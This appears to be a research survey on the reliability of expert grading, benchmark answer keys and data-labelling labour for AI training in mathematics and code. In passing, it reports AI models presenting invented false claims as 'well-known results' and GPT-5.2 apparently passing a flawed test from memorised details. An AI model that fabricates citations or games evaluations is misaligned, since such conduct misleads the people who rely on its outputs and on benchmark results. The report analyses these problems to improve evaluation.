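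*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a benchmark of 435 AI solutions to 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, graded the solutions on the competition scale from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of these cases. The experts then settled their disagreements by discussion.

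These graders had more guidance. Each problem came with a marking scheme that awarded points for particular steps and deducted them for particular gaps, and the experts practised together before they started. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. A shared scheme makes graders more consistent even if it is wrong, so some of the agreement on the other 15% could come from following a poor scheme. However, the experts could depart from a scheme when a solution used a different valid method.

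Graders can disagree on points even when the mathematics is simple. For *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two people graded 171 answers from calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. They used the same rubric but gave the same score on only about 45% of the answers, and they often differed by several score levels. The project's reviewers were graduate students, undergraduates and advanced high-school students, who were less qualified than the graders in the other projects. However, the questions involved tasks such as summing a geometric series, which such reviewers should understand well.

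Partial credit is more likely to cause difficulty. In another example from the same project, a student was asked to find the local maximum values of x/(x² + 9). The student made mistakes in the derivative, found the critical point at x = 3 but missed the one at x = −3, and did not calculate the maximum. A teaching assistant using a coarse rubric gave 2 points. An AI grader using a finer rubric, which credited each part of the work separately, gave 5. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible. The different rubrics explain that gap, but graders who share a rubric still have to decide how much credit to give a half-finished derivation.

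The following table sets the figures beside the agreement that chance would produce, where it is possible to estimate it.

| What two graders had to agree on | Source | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a proof is correct | Dekoninck and colleagues | 90.4% | about 51% |
| Exact score from 0 to 3 | Schmitt and colleagues | 56.2% | about 27% |
| Score from 0 to 3, within one point | Schmitt and colleagues | 89.6% | about 63% |
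| Score from 0 to 7, within one point | Ma and colleagues | 87.5% | about 34% |
| Exact quiz score | Yu and colleagues | about 45% | unknown |

The chance figure for exact scores from 0 to 3 follows from the published kappa. The two chance figures for scores within one point are rough because they assume that graders used every score equally often, which they did not. Even so, they suggest that 87.5% on the longer scale is probably the better result, despite being lower. Quoting 90.4%, 89.6% and 87.5% side by side would make three quite different levels of reliability look similar.

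Verdicts on whether a proof is complete can also be reliable even when graders rarely agree on the exact points. For example, two graders could always agree on which proofs are complete but split between 1 and 2 points on every incomplete one. Developers who only need to know whether a proof is correct could ask for that verdict separately, or count only full marks as correct. For training that rewards partial progress, the disagreement about points matters directly, because the points are the reward.

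### Saying what is wrong

Schmitt and colleagues also had graders answer eight yes/no questions about each solution, four about errors and four about achievements. Leaving out cases where either grader chose "not sure" or "not applicable", they agreed at these rates:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% |
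| Invented facts | 74.4% |
| Misunderstood concepts | 74.0% |
| Mistakes in calculation | 70.4% |
| Creative insight | 68.9% |
| Faulty logic | 66.7% |

All eight are yes/no judgements, so differences in scale length cannot explain why labels for the end result are so much more reliable than labels for faulty logic. A grader can check an end result against the known answer. To diagnose an error, the grader has to decide which step failed and whether it was a calculation slip, a bad inference or a misunderstanding, even though one bad line can be all three.

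On some kinds of error, graders may have agreed little more often than they would by chance. They agreed 70.4% of the time on whether a solution contained a calculation error. Two graders who each marked a random 20% of solutions would agree 68% of the time, and more often if they marked fewer. In the benchmark's main results, graders reported each kind of error other than faulty logic in fewer than 20% of solutions. The comparison is uncertain because the solutions with several graders may have contained more errors than those in the main results.

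A named error can show whether a labeller rejected a proof for a good reason, but two experts who rightly reject the same proof will often classify its fault differently. This limits what developers can gain by asking labellers to explain themselves. A model trained to reproduce the classification would partly learn the habits of whoever did the labelling. Asking labellers to point to a particular step is more precise, but the labellers at Qwen also often disagreed about which step went wrong first.

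Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements about scores and found that the second grader had sometimes marked a solution wrong because it cited a result the grader did not know, even though the result existed and applied. They expect this to happen much less often in the benchmark's actual grades, because the people who wrote the problems assign those grades and know their own questions better. That is plausible, and it means 56.2% probably understates how reliable those grades are. But the double grading cannot confirm this, because it does not measure how often a problem's author is right.

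The caveat is less reassuring for labelling in general, because a company that hires a mathematician to check a proof will seldom find the person who posed the problem. Its labellers will usually be in the second grader's position. AI models also invent results, and Schmitt and colleagues describe solutions that present a false claim as a "well-known result". Labellers will therefore approve faulty proofs if they trust unfamiliar citations, and reject sound ones if they don't. At olympiad level most mistakes seem to be approvals of faulty proofs, but in research mathematics labellers can also reject sound ones.

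### Errors that nobody disputes

Double grading finds a flaw in a proof only if at least one judge sees it. The coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus investigated disagreements, so had no reason to look at a proof whose flaw both judges had missed. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, agreement of 90.4% would imply that each judge is wrong on about 11% of proofs instead of 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues state that their estimate assumes independent judgements, but this assumption can't be tested with their data.

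Schmitt and colleagues observed that when AI models go wrong, they usually make a single mistake, present it confidently, and sometimes arrive independently at the same false shortcut. A labeller who has seen that shortcut in several solutions may start to take it for a standard argument.

Check questions have a similar limitation. OpenAI's researchers could test labellers only on errors the researchers had noticed themselves. If they missed a subtle mistake in a check question, a labeller who caught it would lose marks. Discussion and review don't solve this problem, because they end when everyone involved is satisfied, even if they have all missed the same mistake.

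To estimate how often judges share mistakes, researchers could take 200 proofs that two judges had approved and give each to a new judge with several hours to spend on it. If judges only make mistakes by overlooking errors, and do so independently, about two of the 200 proofs should turn out to be faulty. Finding ten or twenty faulty proofs would mean that judges share many of their mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues found a few shared mistakes. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, the labellers agreed that every step was correct although the final answer was wrong. A wrong reference answer could explain some of these cases, and the researchers removed them all. The labellers could see the reference answer and could have noticed the mismatch, so experts probably share more mistakes on solutions where the final answer is right or where there is no answer to compare.

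## Audits of answer keys written by experts

A later check by someone else may catch a mistake that every labeller on a project overlooked. Most published checks of this kind cover benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models. They are also relevant to training, because reinforcement learning on problems with known answers relies on the same kind of answer key. The model writes a solution, a program compares its final answer with the key, and a match earns a reward. On programming tasks, automatic tests replace the key. A wrong key penalises correct solutions and rewards any that reach the same wrong answer, though only training experiments can show how much harm this does.

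### How many answers failed a second check

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) examines MMLU, a set of exam questions that Anthropic used to test people working with a model. Annotators checked a subset by hand, recorded the type of error in each faulty question and, where possible, confirmed the error against the question's original source. They found a non-negligible share of faulty questions, which were hard to fix automatically even when the type of error was known.

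Nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists contributed to the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), one of these agents and independent experts compared the official answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

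Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions (27% of the exam) passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to those that looked repairable, and the new version includes 1,143 corrected questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or the project lacked the necessary expertise.

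The 46% overstates the share of wrong keys because it includes questions where only the worked solution was faulty. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points, from 14% to 52%, on text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points over all text questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the text questions. Four other models' scores give the same figure, and two more give 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the text questions therefore had a faulty question or answer, and there may be more among the uncertain ones.

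Answer keys written by research mathematicians were no more reliable. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, a second mathematician reviewed each problem without knowing its author, but an early re-review of 35 problems still found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%, counting wrong answers and other errors together. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems. It removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the 300 in the easier tiers.

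For code, the best-documented audit concerns SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each bug, and tests it can't see check whether the fix works. The project's developers wrote these tests to accompany their own fix. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks.

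These rates are probably too high, because a serious objection from one developer out of three was enough to remove a task. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the filter would remove 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was likely to remove too many tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in the 500 it kept.

### Wrong answers, unclear questions, faulty tests and outdated facts

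Most of the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam were plainly wrong, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Zhai and colleagues found that plainly wrong answers made up between about 70% and 97% of answer errors, depending on the subject. One physics key, for example, gave a negative value for an energy that has to be positive.

A question can also be faulty even when its author's reasoning is sound. One chemistry question contained incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions. Other questions leave out an assumption, so they allow several answers but the key accepts only one. Training on such questions rewards a model for guessing what the author had in mind.

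Tests for code often have this defect. In one SWE-bench task, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the project's developers later agreed on. A programmer who makes the setting work as the user expected would fail the test.

Correct answers can also go out of date. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, based on the latest research by several named scholars. New research could make its answer key wrong. The audits provide little evidence of how common this is. Zhai and colleagues have a category for questions that later theory has overturned, but it was not the most common problem in any subject. FutureHouse's comparison with the literature would catch outdated answers, but its 30% figure also includes answers that were wrong from the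 start.

The number of errors an audit finds depends partly on whether experts can decide if an answer is right. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check at Alibaba, the auditors judged 37% of the answers wrong and left about 4% undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between two-thirds and three-quarters undecided, so a low count of wrong answers in those fields doesn't mean that the answer keys are good.

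### Questions written to defeat AI

Humanity's Last Exam attracted contributors with a prize pool of $500,000. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Several leading models attempted each question before any human reviewer saw it, and the question normally went forward only if they failed. But a model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the key is wrong. A question with an honest mistake in its key was therefore more likely to pass this stage than a sound question.

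The size of the effect depends on w, the share of submitted questions with wrong keys, and f, the share of sound questions that the models fail. If models never happen to give the same wrong answer as the key, then

share of wrong keys among the questions kept = w / (w + (1 − w)f)

| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong keys after filtering, if 2% before | Wrong keys after filtering, if 5% before |
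|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% |
| 5% | 29% | 51% |
| 2% | 51% | 72% |

The exam's organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys, that would be 3,500 questions, or 27% of the 13,000. This is only an illustration, since contributors could try several versions of the same question.

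Human review was supposed to remove such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed the 13,000 questions to a public set of 2,500 and a private set. In the first round, one to three of them read each question, mainly to help the contributor improve it. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Ríos also traces the high error rate to the rule that models had to fail the questions. After releasing the exam, Scale AI offered rewards for finding major errors in it.

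The table also shows that the problem gets worse as models improve, because they get fewer sound questions wrong but are still marked wrong when the key is wrong. The same applies to training, where a developer who keeps only the problems the current model can't solve, in order to teach it something new, will collect wrong keys along with hard problems.

### Audits of failures alone

An auditor who checks only the questions a model gets wrong will find a higher share of wrong keys than the full set contains. If 5% of all keys are wrong and the model fails 5% of the questions with correct keys, about half of its apparent failures will be questions with wrong keys.

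OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a particular name for a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One description covered a single bug in a number-theory function, but its tests came from an update that had fixed three.

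If all the tasks outside the audit were sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16% of the full set. The true share is probably closer to 16% than to 59%, because tests that o3 passes reliably evidently don't reject all correct solutions. But a model can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it.

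An audit of failures can't find tests that are too lenient, because wrong code that passes never enters the sample. This gap is serious for training, since a lenient test rewards bad solutions. The re-review of "flawless" ChatGPT answers was also selective, because contractors examined only those an AI critic had flagged.

Even the 16% is a poor result for the first review. All 500 tasks had passed it without a serious objection from any of three developers, so all three either missed the 82 faults or considered them minor. The second review may have found more partly because it had more reviewers, but those engineers also knew that a strong model kept failing the tasks, which gave them good reason to look harder.

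### Mistakes by auditors

Auditors disagree with one another and make their own errors. After FutureHouse published its figure of about 30%, the exam's makers ran their own check and got 18%. Part of such a gap can come from borderline answers that one auditor calls wrong and another calls a matter of interpretation.

One correction by Zhai and colleagues is open to dispute. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The auditors changed this to exactly always, because that follows from the theory. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, in which case the question's wording was at fault.

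*HLE-Verified* also contains slips, even though its team's task was to find errors. Its text gives DeepSeek-V3.2's gain on the whole set as 10.79 points, but its results table gives 11.50. Its definitions list contradiction of established facts as the most common defect in the mathematics solutions, but its results list missing information. These slips don't affect the main finding.

### Errors in published proofs

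A computer can check a proof without relying on an auditor's judgement of each step. The largest such check so far covers the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

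Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. They also had to depart noticeably from the published record in 34 places. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true, and Axiom proved it another way. A labeller who approved the 1986 proof because its conclusion was correct would have given a false positive.

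Thirty-four departures in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. This rate and the benchmarks' error rates measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, although the first sounds far better. The classification also had decades of attention from specialists who used its results. Mathematicians have a reason to notice when a theorem they rely on is false, a check that exam answers lack because nobody builds on them.

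With AI, one person can now do a smaller check without a team. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. With only five flagged papers, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly one half, and the result doesn't show how many errors the AI missed.

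Someone still has to confirm each reported error. In *Moratorium*, Knuth told readers that AI had helped them report errors in his books faster than he could read the reports. Most of the recent ones repeated earlier reports, but he insists on verifying everything himself. He will not look at any report submitted after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book it concerns.

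## What expert labelling costs and how the work is organised

Confirming an error in a proof requires someone who understands the proof, and AI developers now hire such people by the hour. In 2008, Snow and colleagues paid crowdworkers about a tenth of a cent per label. Recruiters now offer attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), all the practitioners described choosing between experts, crowdworkers and AI as a major decision. They saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

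### From crowd platforms to contracted professionals

ChatGPT's fluency owes much to thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote sample replies and rated the model's answers. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, Josh Dzieza's feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people in this industry. Almost Social (2026) quotes the feature in English, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) translates it into Chinese. According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on such ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. For other professions, developers set out to create their own tests, and they have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work.

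The result is usually a rubric. One worker writes it, another grades it, and a third writes a "golden output", an ideal answer that meets every criterion. Others write out the reasoning behind the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Some projects simulate a whole workplace. In one, a team of professionals role-played a mining company considering a move into data centres. Such teams produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and minutes, which a second team uses to write tasks that a model fails.

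Developers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their current model fails, which the trade calls "stumpers". As with the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, this filter probably selects faulty rubrics as well as hard tasks, but the number of faulty ones is unknown.

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which began in 2023 by matching engineers with technology companies. It moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals, and in 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article by Lora Kelley. That averages about $133 per person per day, or less than three hours' pay at $50 an hour, so most contractors probably work part-time. Bianet's *Humans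 in the machine* (2026) also names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as major platforms.

Suppliers advertise their workers' credentials. Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI mentions Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. Even if these claims are true, they don't show how often the labels are wrong.

### Pay and screening

Advertised pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles with a median rate of $50 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same job board, compares platforms over the four weeks to 4 December. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, the median was $90, but AfterQuery's median was $114 and Invisible's was $37. In law, medicine and finance, platform medians ranged from $24 to $300.

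Generalists earn less than most specialists. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, by the science writer Horgan (2026), quotes a Mercor recruiting email that also lists grading a model's general reasoning among the duties.

Many data workers earn far less than that. The union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time.

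| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median reported wage | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| All advertised roles, median | $50 | AITraining.jobs |
| Generalist with a degree | $50–60 | Mercor |
| Mathematics and science, US-open roles, median | $90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, US-open roles, medians by platform | $24–300 | AITraining.jobs |
| Attorneys, top advertised rate | $400 | PYMNTS |

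Only the first row shows what workers received. The others are advertised rates, and unpaid waiting or overtime would bring earnings below them.

Applicants for Mercor's generalist role need current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution" and two to three years of experience. They send a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. A conversation that short can check someone's background and fluency, but it can hardly show whether they would notice a missing case in a long proof. OpenAI's entry test for PRM800K did measure that skill.

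Labellers who say they have relevant expertise may be no more accurate than those who don't. Hartmann, in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), asked people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, a person in general or a specific individual. Crowdworkers who had declared skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Hartmann suspects that the platform's category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Seven students recruited for their good results in linguistics classes were right 80.8% of the time, although with such a small group the difference could be due to chance.

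### The price of one label

The olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify* give an idea of what careful labels cost on hard material. Pandit and colleagues report 500 hours of work, which comes to about 16 minutes a step. At $100 an hour, each step would cost about $27, and 800,000 step labels, as many as OpenAI used to train its process reward model, would cost about $21.5 million.

The wage is an illustration, though it is close to the $90 median for mathematics and science. It leaves out the supplier's margin. The hours include three rounds of review. The first round of labelling alone took 90 minutes per solution, which comes to about $16 a step and $13 million in total. OpenAI's own labels probably cost much less, because a step in a school competition problem is much quicker to check.

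A non-expert paid $15 an hour would cost about $4 for the same 16 minutes. If non-experts are right 70% of the time, it takes eleven of them voting independently to match one person who is right 92% of the time, which would cost about $44. At these wages, a vote costs less than the expert only with six or fewer people, which is too few to reach 92% accuracy.

Another possibility is to buy cheap labels and pay experts only to correct them. In *Hard2Verify*, the reviews took 63 minutes per solution. If non-experts did the first round at $15 an hour and experts did the reviews at $100 an hour, a step would cost about $14, half the original price. But this assumes experts could review poor labels as quickly as good ones. It also assumes they would overrule a wrong label, which people often fail to do when they start from someone else's judgement.

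On easier material, the cheapest source depends on which labels one counts. Hartmann paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 labels and students $68.75. Discarding 23 of the 41 crowdworkers with declared language skills raised the crowdworkers' price to $93.33 per 100 usable labels, which made the students look cheaper. However, the filter removed the less accurate half of the attentive workers as well as the inattentive ones. The same filter kept only two of the seven students, so their usable labels would cost about $240 per 100. Correct labels cost about $60 per 100 from the crowdworkers and $85 from the students, but a buyer without reference labels can't tell which are correct.

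AI labels are cheaper by orders of magnitude. Hartmann declines to give a price for them, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss, but cites Morin and Marttinen Larsson, who spent $104 to have GPT-5 label more than 140,000 lines of text. That is less than a tenth of a cent per label, and the labels matched the researchers' own 98% to 99% of the time. The lines were about 30 words long, and a model would take much longer to judge a step in a proof. Even at a thousand times the price, though, an AI label would cost 74 cents, compared with $27 for the expert's. Developers who still pay experts for hard labels must therefore expect those labels to be better than the AI's, or need experts to check the AI's labels.

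### Time targets, cancelled projects and unfamiliar tasks

Labellers can be short of time even when their hourly rates are high. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank. A retail specialist who wrote stumpers had eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half. Supervisors removed people who fell behind and brought in new recruits. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with a target time said it was often too short to complete the task accurately.

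Time targets can also distort the records that managers rely on. Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which tracks their working time to the second. A former television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched it off while reading instructions and whenever a task ran over, and kept working unpaid, so the recorded times were shorter than the real ones. If managers base the next target on such records, it will be too short for anyone who doesn't also work unpaid.

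Work can also stop without warning. Dzieza describes a former journalist, Katya, whose first project paused after two days and never resumed. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to complete as many as possible before they ran out. Stopping to reread a rubric under these conditions reduces a labeller's earnings. Almost Social quotes a worker from Dzieza's feature who, when tasks arrived in the evening, asked how long they would last in order to know "whether I can sleep or not".

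Suppliers can restart a cancelled project on worse terms. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and resumed the work at much lower rates. One worker, Katya, was paid $8 an hour less on her third project than on her first. The work was almost identical, except that she had to defeat the model as well as write rubrics. Mercor tells generalist applicants that projects may end early. Frequent restarts probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because newcomers replace people who had learned the guidelines.

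Unfamiliar work is another likely source of mistakes. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. There is some evidence that lack of knowledge leads to errors. McAleese and colleagues gave it as the reason OpenAI's contractors overlooked some bugs, though they did not measure how many.

Feedback is often poor as well. Dzieza found that labellers seldom know which company they work for or what their data is for, and their contracts forbid them to discuss it even with colleagues. The union report lists unclear evaluation standards among workers' complaints. A labeller who misunderstands a rule will keep applying it wrongly until someone points out the mistake.

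Most of these conditions plausibly affect label errors, but the effect has not been measured. Neither Dzieza nor the union compared workers' labels with reference labels, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a journalist or a union. The survey covers data work in general, so its percentages may not apply to mathematicians paid $90 an hour. No experiment has given labellers the same technical items under the old and new time limits.

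### Labellers who use AI

A labeller under time pressure can ask a chatbot for the answer. When the retail specialist's time limit fell to three and a half hours, she switched off the monitoring program, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change a task so that they would fail it, and had another chatbot make the wording sound human. Data suppliers strictly forbid using chatbots this way because they sell verified human expertise.

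Some crowdworkers were already using AI to do their tasks in June 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries by people and by ChatGPT, and estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. The sample was only 46 summaries, and the task is easy for a chatbot.

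A month later, a larger study on the platform Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. In a further experiment with another 720 workers, asking them directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy reduced the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. Only 11 of the 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, judging by impossibly fast work or traces of ChatGPT's web page in their text, admitted it.

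In this study, the AI-assisted summaries scored higher on quality, keeping 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for the others. But they were much more similar to one another. When the researchers told workers not to use AI, even the summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written kept fewer keywords.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without marking them. The paper cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI to answer open-ended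 questions. Nine of the 155 researchers also said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

Those figures concern written answers, and no comparable estimate exists for experts who judge proofs or code. AI use would be harder to detect in that work. The researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work, but a label such as "step 5 is wrong" is too short to show a writing style. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had crowdworkers label posts about well-being. Its researchers banned AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. They concede that no protocol can rule out AI use completely, and a labeller can always retype a question on a phone.

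Secret AI use doesn't necessarily make individual labels worse. In Hartmann's test the best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, so a crowdworker who copied its answers would have scored far above the average of about 69%. On hard technical items, the effect depends on whether the model or the labeller is more accurate.

The more certain damage is to independence, because labellers who consult the same model share its mistakes. Suppose each labeller and the model are independently wrong on 10% of yes/no items, and the model always gives the same label to the same item. If nobody uses the model, two labellers agree on 82% of items, and the error rate estimated from their agreement is 10%, which is correct. The estimate falls to 8.8% if a third of labellers secretly copy the model, and to 5.3% if two-thirds do. The true error rate is still 10%, but the developer sees agreement rise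 and concludes that the labels are getting better.

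## Training experiments with error-filled labels

How much a wrong label matters depends on what a model learns from it. In theory, more data can make up for random errors but not for mistakes that most labellers share. The proofs of this assume a learner that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already learned a good deal of mathematics before it sees its first label. Researchers have therefore trained language models on data with known errors and tested them afterwards to see what effect the errors had.

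### Hard problems or easier parts

In these experiments, the teacher is whoever supplies the labels or worked solutions, human or AI, and the student is the model being trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the students generally did better than their teachers. Other researchers used easier material instead of labels from weaker models. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions gave good results on harder multiple-choice ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator on easy problems and used it to improve another model's performance on hard ones, based on the idea that judging is easier to learn than solving.

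*Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) used a simulation to compare two approaches to labeling mathematics that demands "expertise or daily practice" from the teacher. The teacher can attempt the hard problems and often get them wrong, or solve easier parts of them and mostly get those right.

The hard problems came with correct solutions and ranged from school competitions to college level. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each one into two or three subproblems and took their solutions from the full solution. In one hard problem, an arithmetic sequence starts at 1, and its first, second and fifth terms form a geometric sequence. The solver has to find formulas for this sequence (2n − 1) and a second one, then add up a third sequence built from both. A subproblem might ask only for the first formula. After removing subproblems that lacked information, took fewer than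 three steps or nearly repeated the original, He and colleagues had 42,274 hard problems and 67,328 subproblems. Solutions averaged 13 steps for the hard problems and 6 for the subproblems.

To imitate a fallible teacher, He and colleagues had AI models attempt each problem three times and kept only problems with at least one wrong attempt. They then replaced correct solutions with wrong ones in stages, raising the outcome error rate (the share of training solutions whose final answer is wrong) from 0% to 100%. They trained the student, Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, first on easier school mathematics and then to imitate these solutions.

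Models trained on hard problems did better on all five test sets than models trained on subproblems. Training on hard-problem solutions with 90% wrong answers beat training on subproblem solutions with 10% wrong answers by about 11 points on MATH and by 17 points on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Raising the share of wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. Across all the error rates, MATH scores varied by only 4.6 points for hard problems and 9.4 for subproblems.

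On JEE-Bench, which uses questions from an Indian entrance exam, a student model trained on solutions to hard problems that were all wrong even scored higher than one trained on solutions with 10% wrong answers. The difference could easily be chance, because the test has 163 questions and the student models got only about 12 to 20 of them right at the error rates with published scores.

### Wrong answers and faulty steps

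A solution can have a wrong final answer and still be mostly correct. If a 13-step solution contains one slip and reasons correctly from there, only 8% of its steps are faulty. He and colleagues therefore also measured the step error rate, the average share of faulty steps in a solution. They did not count a step as faulty if it merely carried forward an earlier wrong number, whereas *Hard2Verify* marked such steps wrong.

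Four other AI models attempted the same hard problems, and a student model was trained on each set of solutions. All five teachers got most of the answers wrong, but they differed greatly in how many of their steps were faulty.

| Teacher | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps in wrong solutions | Student's score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 30.2% | 34% |
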